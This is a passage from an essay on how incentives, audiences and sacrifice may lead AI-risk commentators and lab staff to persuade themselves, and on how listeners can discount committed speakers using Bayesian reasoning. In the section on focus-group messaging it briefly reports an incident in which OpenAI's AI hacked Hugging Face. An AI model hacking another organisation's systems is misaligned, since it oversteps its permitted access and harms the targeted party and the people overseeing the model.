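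People who announce that they have changed their minds are unusual in other ways too. Bengio and Hinton were famous enough for newspapers to report their views, and Yudkowsky had studied his own mistakes. A less prominent commentator who changes her mind may see no reason to write about it, or may think she always held the new view.

All five people in this section came to regard AI as more capable or more dangerous than they had thought. The simplest explanation is that AI improved quickly, which gave skeptics more reason to reconsider. Changes in that direction may also get more publicity, since a scientist who becomes alarmed has an urgent warning to give, while a campaigner who becomes less worried may just stop attending protests. Six of the 11 concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting study lowered their forecasts. The researchers asked everyone for estimates, so participants didn't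 have to decide whether a change was worth announcing.

### A new position to defend

Someone who reverses in public soon becomes publicly committed to the new position. In August 2023, Bengio advised researchers to "avoid painting ourselves as a staunch advocate of a single view." That November he agreed to chair an international scientific report on AI safety, and a later TIME profile said he divided his time between raising awareness of the risks and researching how to reduce them. He may still be as open to evidence as he hoped, but he would have to explain a second reversal to many more people than the first.

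Other people can also make a convert's new position sound stronger than it is. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied having said this to the BBC or anyone else, but *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* repeated the word. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful.

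People can change their minds about AI without becoming less confident. When Yudkowsky published *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a reader asked how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. A later essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argues that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. If so, his reversal in 2002 changed his conclusions more than his confidence, and his warnings since then would need the same scrutiny as his earlier optimism.

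## Are outsiders under less pressure than lab employees to keep believing what they say?

Outsiders are under less pressure from employers than lab employees are, but under more pressure from readers and donors. Nobody has measured which kind of pressure does more to keep people believing what they say. The closest evidence comes from other groups, such as Twitter users and psychotherapy researchers, and suggests that approval and loyalty to an idea can influence people who have no money at stake.

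### The pressures side by side

The table compares lab employees with outsiders who argue about AI in public. Its entries are judgements based on known cases, because no study has measured these pressures in both groups.

| Pressure | Lab employees | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and equity | Large sums that depend on the company's success | Usually smaller sums, but newsletters, books and advocacy jobs may depend on the position itself |
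| Employer control of speech | Confidentiality rules and the risk of losing a job | Little for academics and freelancers, more for paid campaigners |
| Audience and subscribers | Weak for most staff, strong for executives | Strong for anyone who lives on a newsletter, podcast or books |
| Donors | Almost none, though investors matter to executives | Strong at nonprofits, most of which are on the worried side |
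| Colleagues and friends | Strong | Strong among campaigners, weaker for commentators who work alone |
| Personal sacrifice | Rarely financial, but some must justify building something they think is dangerous | Large for activists who gave up studies or careers |
| Cost of reversing | Private doubts cost little, but acting on them may mean resigning | Many people notice, and allies may feel betrayed |

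A lab employee who owns shares gains if investors think well of the company. That gives her a reason to believe that AI will be powerful and that her employer can handle it. The incentive doesn't clearly push her estimate of the risk of extinction up or down, since a frightening warning might impress investors but might also bring regulation.

People who work on AI hold some opinions that suit their careers. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without consent. Thirty-one percent of the practitioners were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a possible conflict of interest, because easier access to data could help practitioners' careers. But most of the practitioners were academics, and almost two thirds of the practitioners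 opposed the practice. People who see nothing wrong with it may also be more likely to enter the field.

Outsiders on both sides earn money from their positions too. Ed Zitron sells a premium newsletter, and Emily Bender, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky sell books. These sums are probably small compared with a senior lab employee's shares, but they depend more directly on holding a particular opinion. A lab engineer can keep her job after deciding that AI is less dangerous than she thought, but a writer whose book warns about AI may lose readers if he decides the same.

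Donations and grants matter mostly on the worried side, because people who believe AI may kill everyone have an obvious reason to give money, start an organisation or take a job at one. People who think this very unlikely usually don't get involved, so those who do argue against the danger are more likely to have some further motive, such as anger at the other side, politics, business interests or enjoyment of debunking. This difference would exist whichever side was right, so skeptics' bad temper and campaigners' better organisation are both weak evidence about who is right.

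Employers can also stop people from speaking. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he thought this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat to take back shares after journalists reported on it. Such agreements can hide what employees think without changing it. An employee who is barred from arguing in public may even be less prone to self-persuasion than a columnist who argues every week.

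Most lab employees have never said publicly how dangerous they think AI is, so they can change their minds without telling anyone. The difficulty comes if they conclude that they should leave, as Jacob Coxon did. For outsiders, the awkward part is admitting the change, because other people can quote what they said before.

### How an audience changes a commentator

Audience capture can begin without any change in belief. Suppose Dana, a columnist, starts a newsletter and writes some alarming posts about AI and some reassuring ones. The alarming posts bring in new subscribers, so she writes more of them. Readers who preferred the reassuring posts leave, and those who remain like her next reassuring post even less. After a year, Dana might sound much more worried even though her private estimate of the risk is still 20%.

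She could then persuade herself, as the debaters did, because she now spends most of her working week looking for alarming arguments. A skeptic whose mockery of AI spreads further than his praise for a new model could likewise drift toward dismissing the technology.

The evidence for the first stage, in which approval changes what people post, is fairly good. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They used software to identify tweets expressing moral outrage, such as anger at a person the writer wanted to see punished. When users received twice as many likes and shares as usual for outrage, they expressed 2–3% more of it the next day.

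That is a small effect, though Brady and colleagues point out that it could add up over time, and that political leaders can receive far more than double their usual approval. The effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer. Experienced commentators may care less about each day's likes, or may have adapted to their audience years ago.

Users in ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage, even after the researchers controlled for the users' own politics. Likes had less influence on these users because they could learn what their network approved of by reading other people's tweets.

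Researchers tested whether approval could cause such changes in two experiments with 120 people each. Participants used an imitation of Twitter and chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and participants gradually chose it more often. But the researchers had told participants to collect as many likes as they could. The experiments show that people can quickly learn what an audience wants, but not how hard they would try to please it without such an instruction.

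Spanish politicians are a closer match for AI commentators because they also have a public role and a record. Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens collected 1.5 million tweets by members of parliament over three years for *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback*. Politicians gave more attention to issues that had earned them likes and retweets. Women received more approval than men for writing about gender, which helps explain why they wrote about it more. However, both politicians and commentators can choose a popular subject without changing their opinion of it.

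The audience that rewards a post may also be unrepresentative. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* reports on 6,135 tweets by US senators. Tweets that dismissed the other party received more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with it constructively, although the wider public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. An AI commentator who judges by likes could therefore wrongly conclude that most of her potential readers want scorn.

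Some posting has little to do with approval. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, adapted a model of how quickly laboratory rats press a lever for food and applied it to 2,696 Twitter users. Users tended to post again sooner after receiving more likes, but they also posted out of habit, and the most frequent posters were the most habitual. The study examined when people posted, not what they wrote. If the finding also applies to content, a commentator who posts twenty times a day may be repeating her views more out of habit than for approval.

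### Does approval change beliefs?

In *The effect of social approval on perceptions following social media message sharing*, Walther, Lew and colleagues measured what people thought after posting. They invented news stories about California politicians, such as a state senator who donated money to a children's hospital and a politician who seemed drunk while visiting one. Of 622 participants, 493 shared a story from their own Twitter accounts with a short comment encouraging others to read it. The other 129 only read the stories and chose the more important one.

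Research assistants with anonymous-looking accounts then gave each shared story between 0 and 20 likes. Most tweets in a small pilot survey had received one like or none, so 20 was a lot. Five to seven days after sharing, participants rated the politician.

Sharing a story by itself made no difference. People who had shared one and received no likes from the researchers rated the politician about the same as people who had only read it. This is evidence against a strong effect of public commitment, although writing a few words above a link is a much weaker commitment than writing a book.

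In one situation, when people had shared a negative story about a politician from the opposing party, more likes did lead them to think worse of that politician. Walther and colleagues had predicted this pattern, so they didn't just pick it out of many results afterward. But 346 people had dropped out or failed to complete the first part of the study, and those who remained may have been unusually trusting.

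The experiment suggests that approval may affect AI commentators' opinion of their opponents more than their opinion of AI. A campaigner who earns likes for attacking a lab executive might come to think worse of him without changing her p(doom). A skeptic who ridicules "doomers" might become more certain that they are fools. Nobody has tested this on people who argue about AI.

### Do people who give up more believe more?

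One argument is that unpaid activists are more exposed to self-persuasion than well-paid lab employees, even though they might seem the least biased people in the debate, because they have to justify what they gave up. It is based on dissonance theory and an experiment in which students paid $1 to tell a lie came to believe it more than students paid $20. An unpaid activist can't tell herself that she works for the money, as a well-paid employee can, so she needs the cause to be worth it.

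Benjamin Schmidt, a 30-year-old German, gave up his doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, according to *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt*, a Walsroder Zeitung article about a PauseAI protest in Berlin in September 2026. As a computer science student ten or twelve years earlier, he had thought a machine smarter than people was possible but at least 50 years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if someone did, other people would deal with it.

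About two years after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, Schmidt looked into AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. It suddenly seemed to him that superintelligence was close, and he was surprised that so few people seemed interested in where AI was heading.

If Schmidt correctly remembers being alarmed about AI before he gave up his doctorate, giving it up can't have caused the alarm. It could still make the alarm harder to abandon, because if AI turned out to be safe, he would have to accept that he had left his research for a mistaken reason. Charles Laughead of the flying-saucer group was in a similar position when he said he couldn't afford to doubt. Nothing in the article indicates that Schmidt feels this way.

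An unpaid activist who stops believing in the danger can look for an ordinary job or return to university, and will probably earn more, while a lab employee who stops believing in her company has to give up her salary to act on it. This is an important reason why unpaid activists might find it easier to change their minds. The sacrifice argument leaves it out because it covers only what people have already lost.

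Experiments give the argument limited support. The 39-laboratory replication weakened the case for the theory behind the $1 result, but it did not test whether sacrifice strengthens belief, because the researchers did not ask anyone to give anything up.

In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills asked some women to read embarrassing passages aloud before joining a discussion group, while others had an easier test or none. All of them then heard a recording of a very dull discussion, and the women who had taken the most embarrassing test rated it highest. But the experiment had only 63 participants, and liking a group after struggling to join it is different from believing a forecast about AI.

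If Coxon is right that insiders sincerely fear what they are building, they may have something to justify too. They have a strong motive to believe that the work would go ahead without them, or that their company is more careful than its rivals. Either belief may be true. But if dissonance changes minds at all, it should affect someone who thinks her work might end the world at least as much as someone who left a doctorate to protest against that work.

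### When the interest is a belief

Psychotherapy researchers are the best-studied example of people whose main stake is in an idea. Many have invented, practised or taught one of the treatments they compare. Researchers call this allegiance, and the allegiance effect is the tendency for trials to favour the treatment the researcher already preferred.

In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 comparisons of treatments and found a correlation of 0.85 between researchers' allegiance and their results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Later estimates were much lower. Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 reviews in 2013 and found an average correlation of 0.26. In practical terms, about 58% of the trials with above-average allegiance would have above-average results for the favoured treatment, compared with 50% if allegiance didn't matter. (This assumes that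 both measures follow a bell curve.)

Munder and colleagues also found that the allegiance effect was related to the reviewers' own allegiance to the idea that such a bias exists. Research on bias therefore calls for the same caution as any other research.

The correlation doesn't prove that loyalty distorted the trials. A researcher may prefer a treatment because it did well in earlier trials, just as Dana may worry about AI because of good evidence. Therapists who believe in a treatment may also deliver it better. The more troubling explanation is that researchers compare their preferred treatment with a weak version of its rival. Commentators can do something similar by answering only the other side's weakest arguments.

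Medical ethicists disagree about whether such loyalty counts as a conflict of interest. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in 2016 that it doesn't, because everyone has beliefs and can't get rid of them, whereas a researcher can refuse a company's money. They worried that a broader definition would distract from financial conflicts and give people an excuse to exclude others for their opinions or background. Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth replied in 2018 that non-financial interests can also do serious harm and that ignoring them is dangerous.

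Bero and Grundy have the better case about disclosure rules. A journal can ask an author to declare shares in OpenAI, but it would achieve little by asking Soares to declare that he thinks AI is dangerous, since that is clear from the title of his book. But their argument doesn't show that beliefs bias people less than money does. An outsider with no conflict of interest by their definition could still judge evidence as unfairly as a shareholder.

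### How executives' writing changed

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) is the only study to compare AI leaders' writing over time in this way. It covers 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025 by seven executives and investors: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

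Pérez-Urbina marked sentences that expressed great faith in technology, such as promises of a utopian future, and sentences that challenged it, such as proposals for solutions that don't rely on technology. He weighted these and allowed for the length of each text to produce one score for faith and another for criticism. A text with 10 points for faith and 5 for criticism has an overall score of 10 − 5 = 5. Its balance is

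5 / (10 + 5) = 0.33

where 0 is completely one-sided and 0.5 is perfectly balanced.

Five of the seven scored higher overall in their later text, and four of those five also became less balanced. Pichai's 2020 article on regulation was slightly critical and fairly balanced, while his 2025 speech on a "golden age of innovation" was strongly favourable and one-sided. Khosla changed similarly between 2017 and 2024. Suleyman became more critical.

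This is weak evidence of self-persuasion, even though it looks like what self-persuasion would produce. Pérez-Urbina warns that the differences may reflect each text's purpose and audience. His method made this more likely because he preferred to choose two different kinds of text by each author. Amodei's first text was a set of remarks on safety policy at a government summit, and his second was a long essay on how AI could improve the world. Anyone would probably sound more hopeful in the second. Altman's score rose sharply between July and September 2024, which seems too quick for a deep change in belief.

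The study can't show whether insiders' positions harden more than outsiders' do, either. Three of its seven authors are investors who don't work for a frontier lab, and nobody has scored campaigners' and skeptics' texts in the same way. A useful comparison would need several texts of the same kind from each person, such as all their newspaper columns on AI risk, and scorers who couldn't see the author or date. It would still measure only what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

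### A view from inside the labs

A safety researcher at a leading lab said in an online discussion that working there distorts people's judgement. By the researcher's account, staff have an incentive to choose research that helps the company's products, and not to think too hard about how a method that works today might eventually fail. They trust what they can see in current models far more than abstract arguments, and they overestimate how much they know that outsiders don't.

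Another participant supported the last point with a warning Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, once gave Henry Kissinger about secret intelligence. Ellsberg said people who gain access to it soon stop learning from anyone without access, because they keep wondering what that person would say if he knew what they know. He said it takes them two or three years to notice how often the secret information is wrong or incomplete. Most lab employees have not been at a lab that long.

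Outsiders face almost none of this kind of pressure, but the same researcher thought that LessWrong had its own distortions in roughly the opposite direction. He considered the forum much closer to sane than the labs and recommended spending time in both. Other participants mostly agreed with his criticism of the labs, which is unsurprising on a forum where many people already distrust them, as one participant said.

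His account is more useful than an outsider's guess because he has seen both places, but it is still one person's impression. He suggested checking it by looking at how lab employees' predictions go wrong. He thought they often underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how alarmingly it will misbehave.

### Whose forecasts came true?

Benjamin Todd, who has written for years about the possibility of AGI, published a comparison of this kind in October 2026, titled *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take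 six to 18.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 (median) | AI will solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054 | OpenAI announced its model's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic will together have revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | They had reached $100 billion by July |
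| Todd | AI will score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | It had scored 94% by September |
| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company will earn $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |

Gary Marcus also misjudged AI's progress in mathematics. When Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

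The *AI 2027* forecasters underestimated revenue but slightly overestimated the overall pace of progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a change they expected to take 12 months would take 16. They therefore made much the same mistake as the company leaders, although neither works for a lab. A shared belief in fast progress could explain this better than pressure from an employer.

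Todd's comparison doesn't test the lab researcher's claim, because he scored company leaders and not their staff. It also compares the groups imperfectly, since they didn't all answer the same questions and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss. He had a position of his own to defend, because critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But he was frank about his own errors, such as putting the chance of AI solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

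### Why accuracy doesn't rule out self-persuasion

People can persuade themselves of something true, so Todd's results don't necessarily show that company leaders had judged AI more honestly than anyone else. In the debating tournaments, chance decided who argued the side that the facts supported. Preparing a speech moved the debaters on that side toward the truth and their opponents away from it. The process was the same for both, but someone who looked only at their accuracy would have thought that only one side was biased.

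Company leaders may have been in the same position as the luckier debaters. They had a financial reason to expect fast progress, and progress was fast. They also had better information than most forecasters because they could see models before release. And they had some control over the outcome, since they decided how much to spend and when to launch products. Todd's comparison can't separate these advantages from good judgement. If progress had been slow that year, the superforecasters might have seemed to have better judgement than the leaders.

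Few of the superforecasters had a book, a following or a salary that depended on slow AI progress, yet they were among the least accurate. Ordinary caution about dramatic change can explain their mistake without self-persuasion.

To detect self-persuasion, a researcher would need to know how a person's belief changed after they began arguing for it, and whether the evidence justified the change. Self-persuasion can make a forecast more accurate. If arguing for early AGI made Todd expect faster progress than he otherwise would have, it improved most of his forecasts, because they were still too low.

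## How much should a listener discount a committed speaker?

A listener should discount a committed speaker's claim according to how likely she would be to make it if she were wrong. The listener should therefore usually learn little when she repeats her position and a lot when she unexpectedly concedes a point. Her arguments should be judged separately, because the listener can check them without trusting her.

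### One warning, three speakers

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing a statement, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a warning about AI is true, which makes the prior odds 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A committed campaigner would give the warning with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.85 if it is false. When she gives it, the listener's odds become

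0.25 × (0.95 / 0.85) = 0.28

which is a probability of 0.28 / 1.28, or 22%. The table compares her with a less committed speaker and with a committed opponent, who has dismissed such warnings for years but might concede that this one is right. All the numbers are invented.

| What the listener may hear | Probability if the warning is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after hearing it | Estimate after not hearing it |
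|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committed campaigner gives the warning | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 22% | 8% |
| The less committed speaker gives the warning | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 43% | 11% |
| The committed opponent concedes | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 79% | 15% |

The ratio can be close to 1 even if the campaigner isn't lying, because if she has persuaded herself, she will sincerely give the warning in many of the cases where it is false. Her statement still raises the estimate slightly, so a listener who becomes less worried because a campaigner sounds worried has discounted too much. If she unexpectedly declined to give the warning, the estimate would fall to 8%.

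Political leaders can use biased advisers in the same way. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, drew on a 1985 model by Calvert to argue that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser's would not. But such surprises are rare. In the example, the listener has only about an 8% chance of hearing the opponent concede.

A concession is also weaker evidence if the opponent might have made it for some other reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he would concede even if the warning were false, perhaps because he has found a more sympathetic audience. The ratio then falls from 15 to 3, and his concession raises the listener's probability that the warning is true only to 43%. Daniel Litt had no obvious reason of this kind to concede his bet on AI and mathematics, so his concession is more informative.

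Repeating a claim adds almost no evidence for it. Once the imaginary columnist Dana has given her talk on AI risk, she will almost certainly give it again next month whether or not she is right. A listener learns something from her fortieth talk only if she would have cancelled it after seeing evidence against her view. But people seem to give repetition more weight than this. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025), which describes four preregistered experiments, reports that repetition makes both a statement seem truer and its source seem more credible.

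### Ten speakers from one circle

When ten people give the same warning, the strength of their combined evidence depends on whether they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 3, like the less committed speaker. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and the listener should be more than 99.99% sure. If nine of them only repeat what the tenth believes, the ratio is still 3 and the estimate stays at 43%.

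The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the reason in a paper on how novices can choose between experts (Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a guru with slavish followers as his main example). If X and Y both believe a claim, their combined likelihood ratio is X's own ratio multiplied by

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

If Y is equally likely to follow X into a true belief and a false one, this fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence beyond X's. This holds even if Y follows X only 40% of the time in both cases.

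Few people in the AI debate are slavish followers, but many of them read the same essays and share friends and funders. Goldman would give weight to a second speaker who might have caught the first one's mistake, either through her own evidence or by looking for objections to his reasons before accepting them. Yoshua Bengio found one of Geoffrey Hinton's arguments important, but he was capable of rejecting it, so his agreement should count for something. If a second speaker would join the first with probability 0.9 when the warning is true and 0.75 when it is false, her agreement raises a listener's estimate that the warning is true from 43% to 47%.

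Highly committed speakers each add little evidence, even when they are independent of one another. Ten campaigners who had never met, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.85, would together move the listener from 20% to 43%, which is as far as a single speaker with a weaker commitment would move him.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees with Goldman that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' opinions could add evidence if the followers chose their leader well. If people who carefully check forecasting records mostly end up trusting one researcher, the size of her following is some evidence that she is reliable, even if none of them has examined her latest claim. But many commentators gain a following by being entertaining or by confirming what people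 already think, so a listener would need to know how the followers chose.

### Do audiences notice when someone argues against their interest?

Audiences do seem to give an opponent's concession roughly the extra weight it deserves. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams in which a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. His criminal record would normally make people distrust him, but it gave him no obvious reason to want tougher policing.

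In an experiment published in 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at what listeners infer. Wood (1978) describes it in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants learned about a town whose main company was polluting a river. A candidate for mayor gave a speech calling for major changes to the company's waste disposal. Some participants read that he had been affiliated with industry, others with environmentalists. The researchers also varied whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

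The lawyer was more persuasive when his speech went against what people expected from his background or his audience. When he told a sympathetic audience what it wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere. When he said what his background predicted, they thought he was sincere but doubted he was right, because they suspected his past had biased his view of the facts.

Self-persuasion is a reason to doubt that a speaker is right, even if she is sincere. A campaigner who gives up her career or stops saving for retirement may convince listeners that she means what she says. Her sacrifice is much weaker evidence that she is right, since people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

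Audiences don't always apply the discount, though. Wood cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano in which speakers who said what people expected of them lost a little credibility but were just as persuasive as speakers the audience knew nothing about. In her own experiment, 288 students read arguments against their own opinions on campus pornography. They thought the speaker was less biased when his position didn't fit his earlier views on free speech, but the evidence about whether he changed their minds was too weak to rely on.

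It can also be hard to tell which claims serve a speaker's interests. In July 2026, the research firm Engagious showed focus groups a message that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's AI had hacked Hugging Face, and the new message was much more persuasive. The comparison is only suggestive, because the firm also changed other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the two versions. But it makes sense that an incident would persuade more people than a warning, since listeners may disagree about whether executives profit from frightening people, but the hacking happened regardless of who benefits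 from describing it.

Some evidence suggests that frightening talk about AI was not simply good for business. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a 2024 article, surveyed public statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that only Musk explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos dismissed the idea. In 2015 Altman called AI probably the greatest threat to humanity, but he became more reassuring as OpenAI grew. If talk of extinction reliably attracted money, more executives should have talked about it. Plans to sell shares may since have changed the incentives at OpenAI and Anthropic.

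### The speaker's argument

Nate Soares sells a book that warns about AI, and Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies. These interests are reasons to treat either man's conclusion as weaker evidence, but they don't show a mistake in his reasoning. Rejecting an argument because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. If Soares gives a reason to expect AI companies to lose control of their systems, that reason is as good as it would be if someone with no stake in the question had given it.

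A listener can discount a speaker's verdict without committing a fallacy, because a verdict is evidence only if the speaker's beliefs tend to depend on what is true. A listener who understands an argument completely hardly needs the verdict, but few listeners understand one that well, and even those who can follow each step may not know what the speaker left out.

A committed speaker will argue for her position whether or not it is true, so a listener can learn more from the quality of her argument than from the fact that she made one. Suppose she would find a strong argument with probability 0.6 if her warning is true and 0.2 if it is false. A strong argument then raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 43%, just as the less committed speaker's word did. She would have only a weak argument with probability 0.4 if the warning is true and 0.8 if it is false, so a weak argument lowers the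 estimate from 20% to 11%.

A listener can therefore move away from a speaker's position without being stubborn. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) examines a similar reaction in politics, where negative information about a candidate sometimes makes supporters like the candidate more. The paper describes situations in which a rational voter would react this way, though other researchers have taken the reaction as a sign of motivated reasoning.

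The listener also has to allow for how hard the speaker searched for arguments. The debaters in Schwardmann's tournaments thought of almost one extra argument for their own side after only 15 minutes. A columnist who searches all week will often find something that sounds strong even if she is wrong. If that raises the 0.2 in the example to 0.5, her strong argument moves the listener only to 23%. He is allowing for the opposing arguments she had no reason to look for, which isn't the genetic fallacy because he isn't rejecting what she said. The easiest way to find those opposing arguments is to ask someone equally committed to the other side.

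Goldman suggests that listeners who can't judge technical arguments can still watch a debate and notice whether one expert keeps answering the other's points while her own go unanswered. That is some evidence that she knows more. He warns that quick, polished answers are a much poorer guide, since skilled debaters can sound better informed than they are. This warning applies especially to commentators who have been answering the same objections for years.

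### Checking a speaker on either side

Goldman thinks a listener with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert more than a biased rival. But Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do if all the experts may be biased, and suspects this is usually the case. It is common in the AI debate. A listener then has to estimate how likely each speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false, and a few facts about the speaker can help.

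A listener can check whether the view is older than the public role. Yann LeCun doubted language models years before he started a company to develop an alternative, so he can't have formed that opinion because of the company. Altman's 2015 warning also came before OpenAI was founded. The date of an opinion helps the listener work out what evidence the speaker had when he formed it, though an early opinion isn't necessarily well founded. The listener can give the opinion some weight based on that evidence, then add very little each time the speaker repeats it.

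It also helps to know whether the speaker said in advance what evidence could change her mind, and by how much. The ten tasks in Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage make it harder for Marcus to explain away a loss. Advance statements can also show that a speaker's later statements will be uninformative. Blake, a skeptic in the 2023 forecasting study, expected to stay at about 0.2% whatever evaluators found, so hearing Blake repeat that figure after an evaluation would tell listeners nothing about its result.

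Private forecasts are useful mainly when they differ from public ones. If a commentator puts the risk at 50% on stage and 20% in an anonymous tournament, the listener should use the 20%. If both figures are 50%, the commentator is probably sincere but may still have persuaded herself.

Goldman thinks a speaker's track record may be the best evidence of all. A novice can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see who was right. Many forecasts about AI can be checked in the same way, including those about revenue, test scores and the date of the next mathematical breakthrough, but the most important forecast, about extinction, can't. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy wasn't correlated with how much they worried about 2100. A good record on next year's test scores is therefore a reason to trust someone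 about the following year's, but only a weak reason to trust them about extinction.
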